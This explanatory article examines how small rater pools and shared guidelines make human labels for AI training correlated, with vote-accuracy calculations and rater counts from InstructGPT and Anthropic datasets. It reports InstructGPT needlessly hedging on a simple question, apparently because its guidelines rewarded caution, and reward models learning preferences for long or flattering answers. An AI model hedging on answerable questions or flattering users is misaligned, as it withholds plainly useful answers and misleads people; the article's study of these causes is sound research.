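# Small rater pools and shared guidelines as causes of correlated human labels

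## What are correlated labels, and how are human labels for AI made?

AI developers pay people to judge text, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, whether a request is dangerous, or whether a reply insults someone. These people are raters, though many papers call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, and each judgment they record is a label. Developers use labels both to train AI systems and to test them. Because any rater can make a mistake, developers often collect several labels for the same item and take a majority vote, which assumes that different people make different mistakes. That assumption fails when errors are correlated, meaning that raters are wrong on the same items, or in the same direction, more often than they would be by chance.

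Suppose a user asks a chatbot what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. One answer is that the pumpkin bursts. The other is a paragraph on how nobody can accurately predict the outcome, with a list of factors and possible results. Five raters compare the two answers, each working alone. Their written guidelines reward caution, and all five choose the second answer, which is worse. Five more raters with the same guidelines would probably vote the same way, so the five votes give the developer hardly more information than one.

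The vote is invented, but the question and the hedging answer are real. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and gave this answer as an example of the model's simple mistakes. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", but they ran no experiment to isolate the instruction's effect. They called for more study of how instructions affect labels and models.

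### From rater to model

Raters' choices usually influence a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest version into four steps. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines the rankings. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that scores any possible output, and finally adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

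For InstructGPT, most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and some from the raters themselves. For each prompt, a rater ranked four to nine outputs. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. Each pair is a preference label, a record of which output the rater judged better, and the reward model learned to give the preferred output the higher score. The reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts. The last stage of training used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model scored the outputs instead, so any habit the raters shared was built into the scores.

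Thirty-six pairs from one ranking all come from one person judging responses to one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned its training examples too closely. They fixed this by keeping the pairs from each prompt together. The fix addresses dependence within one rater's work, but not dependence between raters.

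Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater because of cost, so labels often couldn't be combined by vote. Instead, the reward model combined them by fitting a single scoring rule to all the raters' choices. Mistakes by different raters push that rule in different directions and largely cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs, but a habit the raters share biases it in one direction.

Safety labels, which record whether a prompt or an output is harmful, are made in a similar way. InstructGPT's raters answered yes-or-no questions about whether each output contained violent content, denigrated a protected class, or gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because it made raters speculate too much about how somebody would use the text.

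Training has changed a good deal since 2022. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one component of a longer process that also includes training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference labels now matter most for style and for subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where nobody can check the raters' judgments against a right answer. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

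### Independence once the true answer is fixed

Competent raters should agree often because they are judging the same thing, so their labels can be correlated even when nothing is wrong with the labeling. "Independent" therefore cannot mean that knowing one rater's choice doesn't help you predict another's. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) uses a jury as an example. Learning that one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and that the next juror will think so too.

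Voting relies on raters' labels being independent conditional on the truth, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one person's opinion carries no information about another's. For preference labels, this can be tested on the pairs in which the first answer really is better. If learning that one rater chose the second answer makes it more likely that another rater did too, their errors are correlated.

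Raters' labels can be correlated even if the raters never interact. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes every juror see the good in the defendant. Even among innocent defendants, one juror's vote of "innocent" then suggests that the weather is sunny, and so that other jurors will vote the same way. The weather is a common cause of the votes, in addition to the truth. A guideline that rewards caution has the same kind of effect, because it pushes all raters' labels in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume that votes are statistically independent because voters do not influence one another. One voter's error makes it more likely that something misleading is acting on all of them.

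If we hold fixed both the right answer and the common causes of raters' choices, such as the guideline, the remaining differences may well be private to each rater, which would make their choices independent. But Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic argument for majority voting, also requires voters to be right more often than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the more common causes one holds fixed, the more likely it is that in some of the resulting cases the typical voter is wrong more often than right. Pumpkin questions under a pro-hedging guideline are plausibly such a case. If so, a majority vote of fifty raters would produce the wrong answer more reliably than a vote of five.

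Dataset builders mostly have to assume that raters' errors are not correlated. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, observes that methods for inferring true labels from several raters typically either lack guarantees for later analysis or rest on strong, untestable assumptions. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a public competition on judging which stories resemble each other, twelve raters on one platform labelled the data. The organisers inferred from the raters' agreement that a single rater was right 78 percent of the time, and that a label on which two raters agreed was right almost 92 percent of the time. The higher accuracy of agreed labels depends on two raters being unlikely to make the same mistake independently. The organisers warn that their simplifying assumptions do not fully hold, and they treat 89 percent accuracy as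 an upper bound.

This assumes that a true answer exists. Some questions have no answer to look up, such as whether a joke is offensive or which of two condolence letters is kinder, and for these "error" needs a stated standard. The standard depends on which of three roles distinguished by Coyne the raters have: standing in for the designers, giving evidence about facts or community opinion, or deciding with some authority of their own. The pumpkin answer is an easier case because OpenAI's own researchers listed it as a mistake, so it fails even by the standard of the people who wrote the guidelines.

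### Slips, shared errors and leans

Wrong labels are not always correlated. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) use a model of error from survey research and psychology to split each rater's error into parts that belong to the moment, the rater and the item. In their examples, raters check factual claims. A rater who marks a true claim about Venus as true in one session and false in the next has slipped, perhaps from tiredness. A rater without medical knowledge who twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D has a stable tendency. Some claims are so ambiguous that both raters make the same mistake.

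Pooling labels removes some of these errors but not others. Random slips fall on different items for different raters, so a vote removes most of them. An error that many raters share on a particular item survives the vote. If every rater lacks the chemistry to notice a wrong boiling point, five votes are no better than one, although the raters' errors on the next item may be unrelated. A constant bias also survives the vote, and because it skews labels in the same direction on item after item, a reward model can easily learn it. Lambert gives examples such as a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter the user, and warns that such biases in preference data pass easily to the finished model.

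Rater errors are correlated when most of the pool is biased in the same direction. Individual biases may cancel out, as when one rater is strict and another is lax. A shared bias is hard to detect because statistical models of rater error rely on differences between raters.

In a case study, Chew and colleagues analysed 500 items, each labelled by four raters who decided whether one sentence follows from another. Error rates varied most from item to item, less from rater to rater, and least from one round of labelling to the next. This is decent evidence that mistakes have a structure and are not just noise. However, an "error" in this part of the analysis was a departure from the consensus label, so if all four raters had made the same mistake on an item, their labels would have counted as correct.

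### Four shared causes

A shared cause is anything that affects many raters at once. Four shared causes recur in datasets for AI, and InstructGPT's dataset had all four.

The rater pool, meaning everyone whose labels enter the dataset, was small, with about 40 contractors, so one person's quirks could affect many labels. The contractors also had similar backgrounds. Most were English speakers who lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) write in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that when raters' characteristics correlate with the labels they give, different raters produce different labels, which lead to different models.

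The third cause is common training, often by a vendor, a company that recruits, trains and manages raters for AI developers. OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork and Scale AI but ran much of the preparation itself, with a screening test, an onboarding process and a shared chat room for questions. A ruling on one contractor's difficult case could reach everyone in the chat room. The fourth cause is the guidelines. Every rater on a task works from the same definitions and examples, so one badly chosen rule can affect every label it applies to. Vendors and detailed guidelines are still in use. Lambert describes buyers and vendors in 2026 agreeing on intricate instruction documents, covering many corner cases and priorities, before data collection starts.

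AI-assisted labelling came later and is another cause of correlated labels. Raters who see a label suggested by a model can come to rely on it, a risk that Eckman and colleagues call automation bias.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers commonly judge the quality of labels by inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same label, sometimes corrected for chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these statistics, describes them as measures of consistency and high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines. This is correct, but clear guidelines make raters consistent whether or not the guidelines are good, so even perfect agreement, like that of the five pumpkin raters, does not show that the labels are good.

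A dataset can be good even if agreement between its raters is low. If raters are usually right and their errors are independent, their individual labels will often differ while the majority label is correct. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) concluded in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality collection of labels.

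Agreement among raters rules out random labelling, but it doesn't show whether the raters are right or share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI judges, treats both explanations as possible and updates the odds of each as new judgments arrive.

Raters can be checked against gold questions, whose answers are fixed in advance, but what the check shows depends on who fixed the answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, three raters from a specially trained in-house team labelled each item. They matched the gold answers 91 percent of the time on average, and all three gave the same label 81 percent of the time. Yet their average score on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only 0.28. Part of the gap arises because such measures can be low when nearly every item deserves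 the same label. The gold answers came from a second team with more expertise and more training on the same guidelines, so the 91 percent match shows that the raters understood the guidelines. A mistake in the guidelines could have led both teams to the same wrong answers without lowering that figure.

A bias shared by human raters can make a better AI system look worse. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace human raters. In simulations where the humans shared a bias and the AI did not, the more accurate AI agreed with the humans less, and the share of better models that passed fell to about 0.90 on all three tests compared.

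## How much is lost when raters share a cause of error?

Suppose several raters score the same chatbot answer for helpfulness and the developer averages their scores. Averaging reduces error less when the raters' errors are correlated, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### Averaging correlated scores

Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error, which is the average squared distance from the mean and measures how widely the errors scatter. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' errors. It is 0 if the errors have no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 if they always do so in exact proportion.

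Now add up the errors of k raters. Each error contributes its own variance, which makes kσ² in total. Each rater also forms a pair with each of the k − 1 others, and every such pairing contributes a covariance of ρσ², which makes k(k − 1)ρσ². Turning the sum into an average means dividing by k, and this divides the variance by k²:

variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

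If each of k raters has error variance σ² and every pair of raters' errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k. When ρ is zero, this equals σ²/k, so the average of ten raters has a tenth of the error variance of one. When ρ is positive, adding raters shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

An easier way to read the result is to ask how many independent raters would give an average with the same variance. This is the effective number of raters:

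effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As the number of raters k grows, the effective number of independent raters approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the raters' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, five raters are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, fifty are equivalent to about 3.2, and no panel is equivalent to more than about 3.3.

Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, set out the idea of an effective sample size in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources, such as experts with similar training, gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that each further source can quickly come to add almost nothing. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same limit for any group of fallible problem-solvers,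 human or machine. At a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand gives about as much information as ten independent members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

### A lean common to the whole pool

The formula describes how errors scatter around their mean. If that mean isn't zero, adding raters doesn't reduce it. Suppose a guideline leads every rater to score hedged answers half a point too high, and their errors are otherwise independent, with a variance of 1. The expected squared error of the average of k raters is then the squared bias plus the variance of the average, or 0.25 + 1/k. This is 0.45 for five raters and 0.26 for a hundred, and nearly all of the 0.26 comes from the bias.

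A lean like this doesn't show up in ρ when ρ is measured within the pool, because every rater is half a point high and their remaining errors are independent. If the developer might have written other guidelines, with other leans, the half point is one draw from a range of possible leans, so it counts as correlated error and belongs in the ρσ² term. If the developer will always use these guidelines, the half point is a constant bias, but it damages the labels just as much.

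Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models each judge's bias as the sum of a part common to all judges, a part shared within a panel, and a private part, with fresh noise added to each judgment. Averaging does not reduce the common part. If the rest of the judges' biases are correlated at 0.9, averaging twelve judges who trained alike reduces this part about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's. Such a panel produces repeatable scores that are almost as biased as a single member's, so a developer who judged it by its repeatability would trust it too much.

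Some shared biases are harmless. Arbuzov points out that a bias that raises every model's score on a leaderboard by the same amount cannot change which model wins. Similarly, when labeling preferences, a rater who is equally generous to all answers still picks the better of two, but one who is generous only to hedged answers will sometimes pick the worse one.

### A guideline that misleads on one item in five

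Many labels are choices, which developers combine by vote. The same formulas apply if a correct label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, but the developer now cares how often the majority is right.

If five raters are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 83.7 percent of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the panel grows.

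Now suppose a guideline misleads the raters on 20 percent of items. Each rater is right only 20 percent of the time on those items and 82.5 percent of the time on the rest, and errors are independent within each kind of item. Each rater's overall accuracy is still 70 percent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.825 = 0.70), so checking the raters one at a time would show no difference.

A majority vote is less accurate when raters share a cause of error. On the ordinary items, the majority of five raters is right 95.9 percent of the time, because correct raters usually outvote mistaken ones. On the misleading items, most raters are usually wrong, so the majority is right only 5.8 percent of the time, much less often than a single rater. Its accuracy across all items is 77.9 percent.

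| Raters voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, misleading guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 77.9% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 79.9% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 80.0% |

Adding raters beyond about fifteen barely improves accuracy. A large panel gets almost every ordinary item right and almost every misleading item wrong, so its accuracy levels off at the share of ordinary items, which is 80 percent. Aksu proves more generally that as a panel grows, its chance of error tends to the probability that the shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same limit for juries whose evidence is sometimes misleading.

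The misleading guideline also raises agreement. Two independent raters give the same label 58 percent of the time, since both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. Under the misleading guideline, two raters agree 70.5 percent of the time. A developer who chose between the two datasets by agreement would pick the one with the worse majority labels.

Keeping only unanimous items doesn't fix the second dataset either. With independent errors, all five raters agree on 17 percent of items, and 98.6 percent of those labels are right. With the guideline, they all agree on 37 percent of items, but only 82.3 percent of those labels are right. Most of the wrong labels are on items where the guideline misled all five raters.

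The correlation behind these figures is moderate. A single label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.0625 comes from the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of item, which all raters share. The shared fraction, ρ, is therefore 0.0625 / 0.21, or about 0.30. By the formula, five such raters are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and adding more raters cannot raise that number above about 3.4.

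### The same correlation can produce different ceilings

The value of ρ alone does not determine how accurate a majority vote will be. The effective number of raters describes how tightly the share of correct votes clusters around its average. The majority is right when that share is above one half, and pools with the same ρ can differ in how often this happens.

In two hypothetical pools, raters are again right 70 percent of the time overall, and ρ is about 0.11. In the first pool, raters are right 55 percent of the time on the hard half of the items and 85 percent on the easy half. In the second, a guideline misleads raters on a tenth of the items, and they are right 25 percent of the time on those and 75 percent on the rest. With five raters, the majority is right 78.3 percent of the time in the first pool and 81.7 percent in the second. With very large panels, the first pool's majority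 does better. Its accuracy approaches 100 percent, because each rater is right more than half the time even on hard items, while the second pool's approaches only 90 percent, because most raters are wrong on the items where the guideline misleads.

If raters' errors are correlated only because some items are difficult, adding raters still makes the vote more accurate, but more slowly. If the correlation comes from a misleading rule, there is a limit to how accurate the vote can become, however many raters are added. A developer with three or five labels per item may not be able to tell which kind of correlation is present.

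*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of language models that give trading signals, explains that correlations between pairs of voters are not enough to determine the accuracy of a three-way vote, which also depends on how often all three are right together. The study therefore assumes that accuracy varies from case to case along a smooth curve called a beta distribution, and proves that a three-way majority then gets steadily less accurate as correlation rises. If each voter is 70 percent accurate and ρ is the value from the one-in-five guideline, a majority of three is right 73.2 percent of the time under its model, compared with 75.6 percent in the table. Correlation lowers the majority's accuracy in both calculations, but the size of the loss depends on the assumption.

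The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1989 model by Boland and colleagues in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. The model fits a rating project in which a senior rater posts a ruling on each case and the others sometimes follow it. Suppose everyone is right 70 percent of the time when judging alone, and the others copy the leader with probability c. When the leader is wrong, each of them is right with probability 0.7 × (1 − c). If c is below about 0.29, this probability is above one half, and a big enough panel will outvote the leader's mistakes. If c is higher, a very large panel is right only when the leader is, which is 70 percent of the time, no better than a single rater. At the threshold, the correlation between the followers' labels is only about 0.08. The correlation was higher in the pool with hard and easy items, yet the accuracy of voting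 there had no ceiling.

Kaniovski (2008) shows that enlarging a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less reliable up to a certain size, and more reliable beyond it. This result comes from one model of dependence, and in the guideline example adding raters helps at every step in the table, from one rater to twenty-five. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that five labels must be better than three.

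### A few raters with thousands of labels each

So far this section has considered a single item that each rater labels once. A developer may also want to measure a pattern across all the labels, such as how often raters prefer the longer of two answers or how strict they are about medical advice. Most preference datasets have few labels per item and many per rater. If a strict rater labels 2,000 items, the same strictness affects all 2,000 labels.

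Survey researchers call this the interviewer effect. People questioned by the same interviewer answer a little more alike than they would by chance, for instance because the interviewer misreads a question or prompts them towards an answer. Eckman and colleagues list "annotator effects" as the counterpart in data labelling. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the size of the effect. University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* defines it as the variance between interviewers divided by the total variance. For labels, it is the share of the variance that comes from differences between raters.

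The mathematics is the same as before, with one rater's m labels in place of k raters' scores. The variance of the overall average grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020) report in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* that ICCs in surveys range from 0.001 to 0.20 and higher, with medians typically below 0.02. With a workload as large as fifty interviews per interviewer, even an ICC of 0.02 gives a design effect of 1.98, which means the variance almost doubles.

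Raters for AI can have much bigger workloads than interviewers. Suppose 20 raters label 2,000 items each, and the ICC is 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.02 = 40.98, so the 40,000 labels give about as much information about the average lean as 976 independent labels, each from a different person. Each rater's 2,000 labels are equivalent to about 49 independent ones, and that figure could not exceed 50 however many more items the rater labeled.

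Spending a labelling budget on more raters can therefore raise the effective number of labels more than spending it on more labels from each rater. If the same 20 raters double their output to 4,000 labels each, the effective number rises from 976 to 988. If the developer instead keeps the total at 40,000 and spreads it over 40 raters, the effective number rises to about 1,900.

The ICC of 0.02 is an illustration. At 0.001, the 40,000 labels would be worth about 13,300 independent labels, and at 0.20 about 100. ICCs from surveys may also be a poor guide to those for raters. The ICC could well be higher for subjective tasks, because a label is the rater's own judgment, whereas an interviewer only influences someone else's answer.

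The figure of 976 concerns a general tendency of the pool, not the accuracy of the label on each item. The design effect could be the same whether all 40,000 labels were correct about their own items or a third of them were wrong. The other 39,000 labels are still useful despite the low effective number, because they carry information about which answers are better on 39,000 other items.

Workloads are also rarely equal. If raters' private leans are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the pool's average lean is proportional to Σw², where w is each rater's share of all the labels, and the effective number of raters is 1/Σw². For 20 raters with equal shares, this is 20. If one of them supplies half of the labels and the other 19 split the rest evenly, it falls to 3.8. With the same ICC of 0.02, the 40,000 labels then carry as much information as about 190 independent ones,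 instead of 976.

All of these figures treat the raters as independent, so they leave out any cause of error that the whole pool shares. The University of Michigan guide lists coders, editors, supervisors and crew leaders as further sources of correlated variance in surveys. In a rating project, a trainer who passed on a private interpretation to all 20 raters would have an effect like a supervisor's. The figure of 976 would then overstate how well the labels represent what other trainers' raters would have chosen.

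A shared guideline can make the ICC and the effective number look better. If it stops raters from following their own habits, they differ less from one another, so the ICC falls and the effective number rises. Survey organisations standardise interviews for this reason. But if the guideline is wrong, it replaces individual biases that would have partly cancelled out with a shared bias that doesn't cancel.

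### What a reward model learns from a shared lean

The distinction between scatter and lean carries over to a reward model, which averages over thousands of comparisons.

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

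Suppose raters share a preference for hedged answers, and answer A hedges while answer B does not. The raters then choose as if A's reward were higher by some amount b. A model that fits their choices well will learn r(A) + b, because nothing in the data separates b from real quality.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about biases caused by raters' condition while they work, uses the Bradley–Terry model to show how a reward model learns a shift that raters share. In its example, a small shift in preference probability, from 0.50 to 0.53, adds about 0.12 to the reward difference.

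With more data, a model learns a shared bias more reliably. Suppose raters pick the hedged answer 53 percent of the time when two answers are equally good. In 100 independent comparisons, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is 5 percentage points, so a 3-point lean is hard to distinguish from chance. In 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, and the lean is six times that size. The estimate converges on 53 percent, though the right answer is 50. If a few raters supply all the comparisons, their individual leans slow this convergence, and the model learns the average lean of those raters plus whatever the guideline adds.

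Random mistakes affect the model differently from shared ones. If raters sometimes pick the wrong answer by accident, equally often in both directions, preference probabilities move towards one half, but the better answer usually keeps the higher probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by training reward models on corrupted labels from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. When half of the labels were replaced with random ones, average accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 84.3 to 75.7 percent, a modest loss for that much corruption.

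When the researchers in the same experiment shifted the ratings systematically instead, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, so a systematic error did less harm than a random one. We would expect this from Arbuzov's point about leaderboards if the shift affected all comparisons equally, because it would then be unrelated to any feature of the answers. A hedging guideline, however, shifts ratings according to whether an answer hedges. A benchmark can also miss a learned preference for hedging entirely if few of its questions compare a hedged answer with a better direct one.

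*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides more direct evidence that reward models pick up stylistic biases. It measured how features such as length correlate with the preferences of trained reward models and of people. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations. The study traced the biases to imbalances between preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Further training on examples designed to counter the biases reduced the models' average miscalibration by 6.9 percent. The study did not test whether raters' shared habits had caused the imbalances. The negative human correlation suggests that a reward model can exaggerate a pattern in its data well beyond what people want, and the next stage of training can amplify that pattern again.

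## How few people label a preference or safety dataset?

A few dozen people produced most of the data in each of the best-documented datasets. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. At Anthropic, about 20 people produced four fifths of an early batch of preference labels, and about 50 produced four fifths of a collection of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave.

All these figures date from 2022, and AI companies have published less about their raters since. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), partly to learn how each company hired and prepared its raters and how many it used. Chalkidis found few details about how companies select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data, and found that recent releases do not disclose how developers collected human feedback.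 The survey lists the InstructGPT paper as the documentation for GPT-3.5 and two Anthropic papers from 2022 as the documentation for the first Claude. Outsiders therefore know a fair amount about the 2022 rater pools but can't tell whether today's are larger.

### InstructGPT's contractors

Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of contractors small because they found it easier to communicate closely with a few people who did the task full-time. They acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

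If the 40 contractors shared the reward model's training prompts equally, each ranked the outputs for about 830 prompts, or between 5,000 and 30,000 pairs before the researchers dropped ties. Ouyang and colleagues give the size of the team but not each person's share, so the effective number of raters is at most 40. If six of the contractors had ranked 80 percent of the prompts, it would have been about nine. Full-time work makes such an uneven split less likely.

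Besides ranking, the contractors wrote a fifth of the prompts in the reward model's training set. They also wrote the example answers from which the model first learned to follow instructions, and nearly nine tenths of the prompts for those answers. These prompts were less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers built several prompts out of a single instruction by swapping the examples in it. The same team carried out the main evaluations of the finished models. A habit that the contractors shared could therefore enter the data at several points, and they would then have rated it as a success in the evaluations.

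Only 19 contractors, fewer than half of the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and the rest came from seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35, and nobody was over 64. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and more than a third had a master's. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in these figures.

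### Anthropic's most prolific workers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had workers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The worker picked the more helpful and honest reply or, in a separate task, the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. By design, each comparison was rated only by the worker having the conversation.

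The researchers started with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They evaluated only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80 percent of the data, and judged them mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. They then drew up a list of "select" workers to keep for the rest of the project. Because only prolific workers could get onto the list, the vetting did nothing to spread the work more widely.

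The select group later had around 30 members, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons in a given week, because they took on more tasks and were paid per task, which encouraged quick conversations. The finished dataset had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

The harmfulness comparisons came from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that 324 US workers made 38,961 attacks on various models between November 2021 and June 2022. All but 17 of these workers came from Mechanical Turk. About 50 workers made about 80 percent of the attacks, an average of some 620 each, while the other 274 averaged 28. Some workers reused a sentence template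 and changed only a word or two. If a prolific worker did this, near-identical attacks could make up a noticeable part of the dataset.

Collecting more labels per item doesn't necessarily bring in more people. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations to see whether others agreed about which attacks had succeeded. The reviewers all came from Upwork, and there seem to have been 15 of them, so each would have read about 200 conversations.

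Both Anthropic papers report the same survey of 115 workers. About four in five were white, close to the share in the US population. Roughly two thirds had a college degree, about twice the national share. Nobody was under 25. Nearly everyone in the select group answered the survey. Of those 28 workers, 19 were white, 15 were men, and 23 were between 25 and 44 years old.

These surveys count people and not labels. If 50 people made most of the attacks, their backgrounds matter far more to the dataset than those of the other 274, but the survey was anonymous and the researchers could not link answers to work. A pool could look balanced on paper while most of its labels came from one kind of person. (Whether a different mix of people would have given different labels is a separate question.)

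### Weighting people by how much they did

The formula for unequal workloads, 1/Σw², shows how far these headcounts overstate the effective size of the pools. If the 20 prolific workers in Anthropic's early batch each contributed 4 percent of the labels, their squared shares add up to 20 × 0.04² = 0.032. If many other people split the remaining 20 percent, their squared shares add almost nothing, and the effective number of raters is 1/0.032, or about 31. Any less even division gives a lower figure, so 31 is an upper bound.

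Assigning 1.6 percent of the red-team data to each of 50 workers and 0.07 percent to each of the other 274 gives an upper bound of about 77 effective workers, less than a quarter of the actual 324.

| Dataset | People | Division of work | Equally active raters, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | about 40 | unknown | 40 |
| Helpful and harmless data, early batch (Bai and colleagues) | more than 20 | about 20 people made 80% | 31 |
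| Helpful and harmless data, select group in a typical week (Bai and colleagues) | about 30 | about half made 80–85% | 21 |
| Red-team attacks (Ganguli and colleagues) | 324 | about 50 people made 80% | 77 |

The true figures could be much lower. If one of the 20 early workers had made a fifth of all the labels, and the other 19 had split another 60 percent evenly, the bound would fall from 31 to 17. Ganguli and colleagues released the red-team attacks with an anonymous number for each worker, so anyone can compute the exact value for the public version.

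Uneven workloads matter for anything that varies between workers, such as how readily they call an attack successful. If all 324 workers had made equal numbers of attacks, then at the same illustrative intraclass correlation as before (0.02), their 38,961 success ratings would carry as much information about the average rating as 11,500 independent ones. Because 50 workers made 80 percent of the attacks, the ratings carry only as much information as about 3,500 independent ones at most.

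### Human labels in 2026

Recent public datasets also rely on few people, like the twelve who labelled SemEval-2026 Task 4, or on few labels per item.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built AIMS, a dataset for training safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful requests. They took prompts from an existing collection and kept those that were hard for other classifiers, with an estimated probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators wrote what they thought the user was trying to achieve and judged whether the request was harmful. Of the 1,275 prompts, 1,050 (82 percent) have only one annotation. The other 225 have about three each on average.

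The annotators often disagreed about whether the prompts they shared were safe or harmful, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.55. For most of AIMS, one annotator alone decided the label, and the researchers had chosen these prompts for being doubtful. A rater's habits probably have the most influence on cases like these. The new labels matched the original collection's on only 72 percent of prompts. The change of annotators may explain part of that difference, but the labelling procedure also changed, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the pool.

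Other projects now use people mainly to check an AI judge. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiagSafe, a safety benchmark in which a language model grades answers with a separate checklist for each prompt. To validate the grader, the researchers collected human labels for 236 answers, treated the labels as correct, and found that the grader agreed with 95 percent of them. They then used it to grade the answers that 11 models gave to 3,489 prompts. That was roughly 38,000 answers, or about 160 for each one that people had labelled. If those people shared a bias, a grader with the same bias would have scored higher on the validation and carried the bias into all its other verdicts.

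### Is a pool of a few dozen too small?

A small pool does not necessarily leave a dataset with its raters' individual leans. If those leans are independent, the pool's average lean is typically one rater's lean divided by the square root of the effective number of raters. This is 18 percent of one rater's lean for 31 raters and 11 percent for 77. Averaged over a whole dataset, pools like Anthropic's could remove most of the individual differences.

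But the average can hide topics that very few people labelled. Anthropic's workers chose their own topics, so one or two enthusiasts may have supplied nearly all the comparisons about a narrow subject such as tax law or tropical fish. A reward model that can recognise the topic could then learn those people's preferences for answers about it. The effective number of raters for that subject might be close to one, even if it is 31 for the whole pool.

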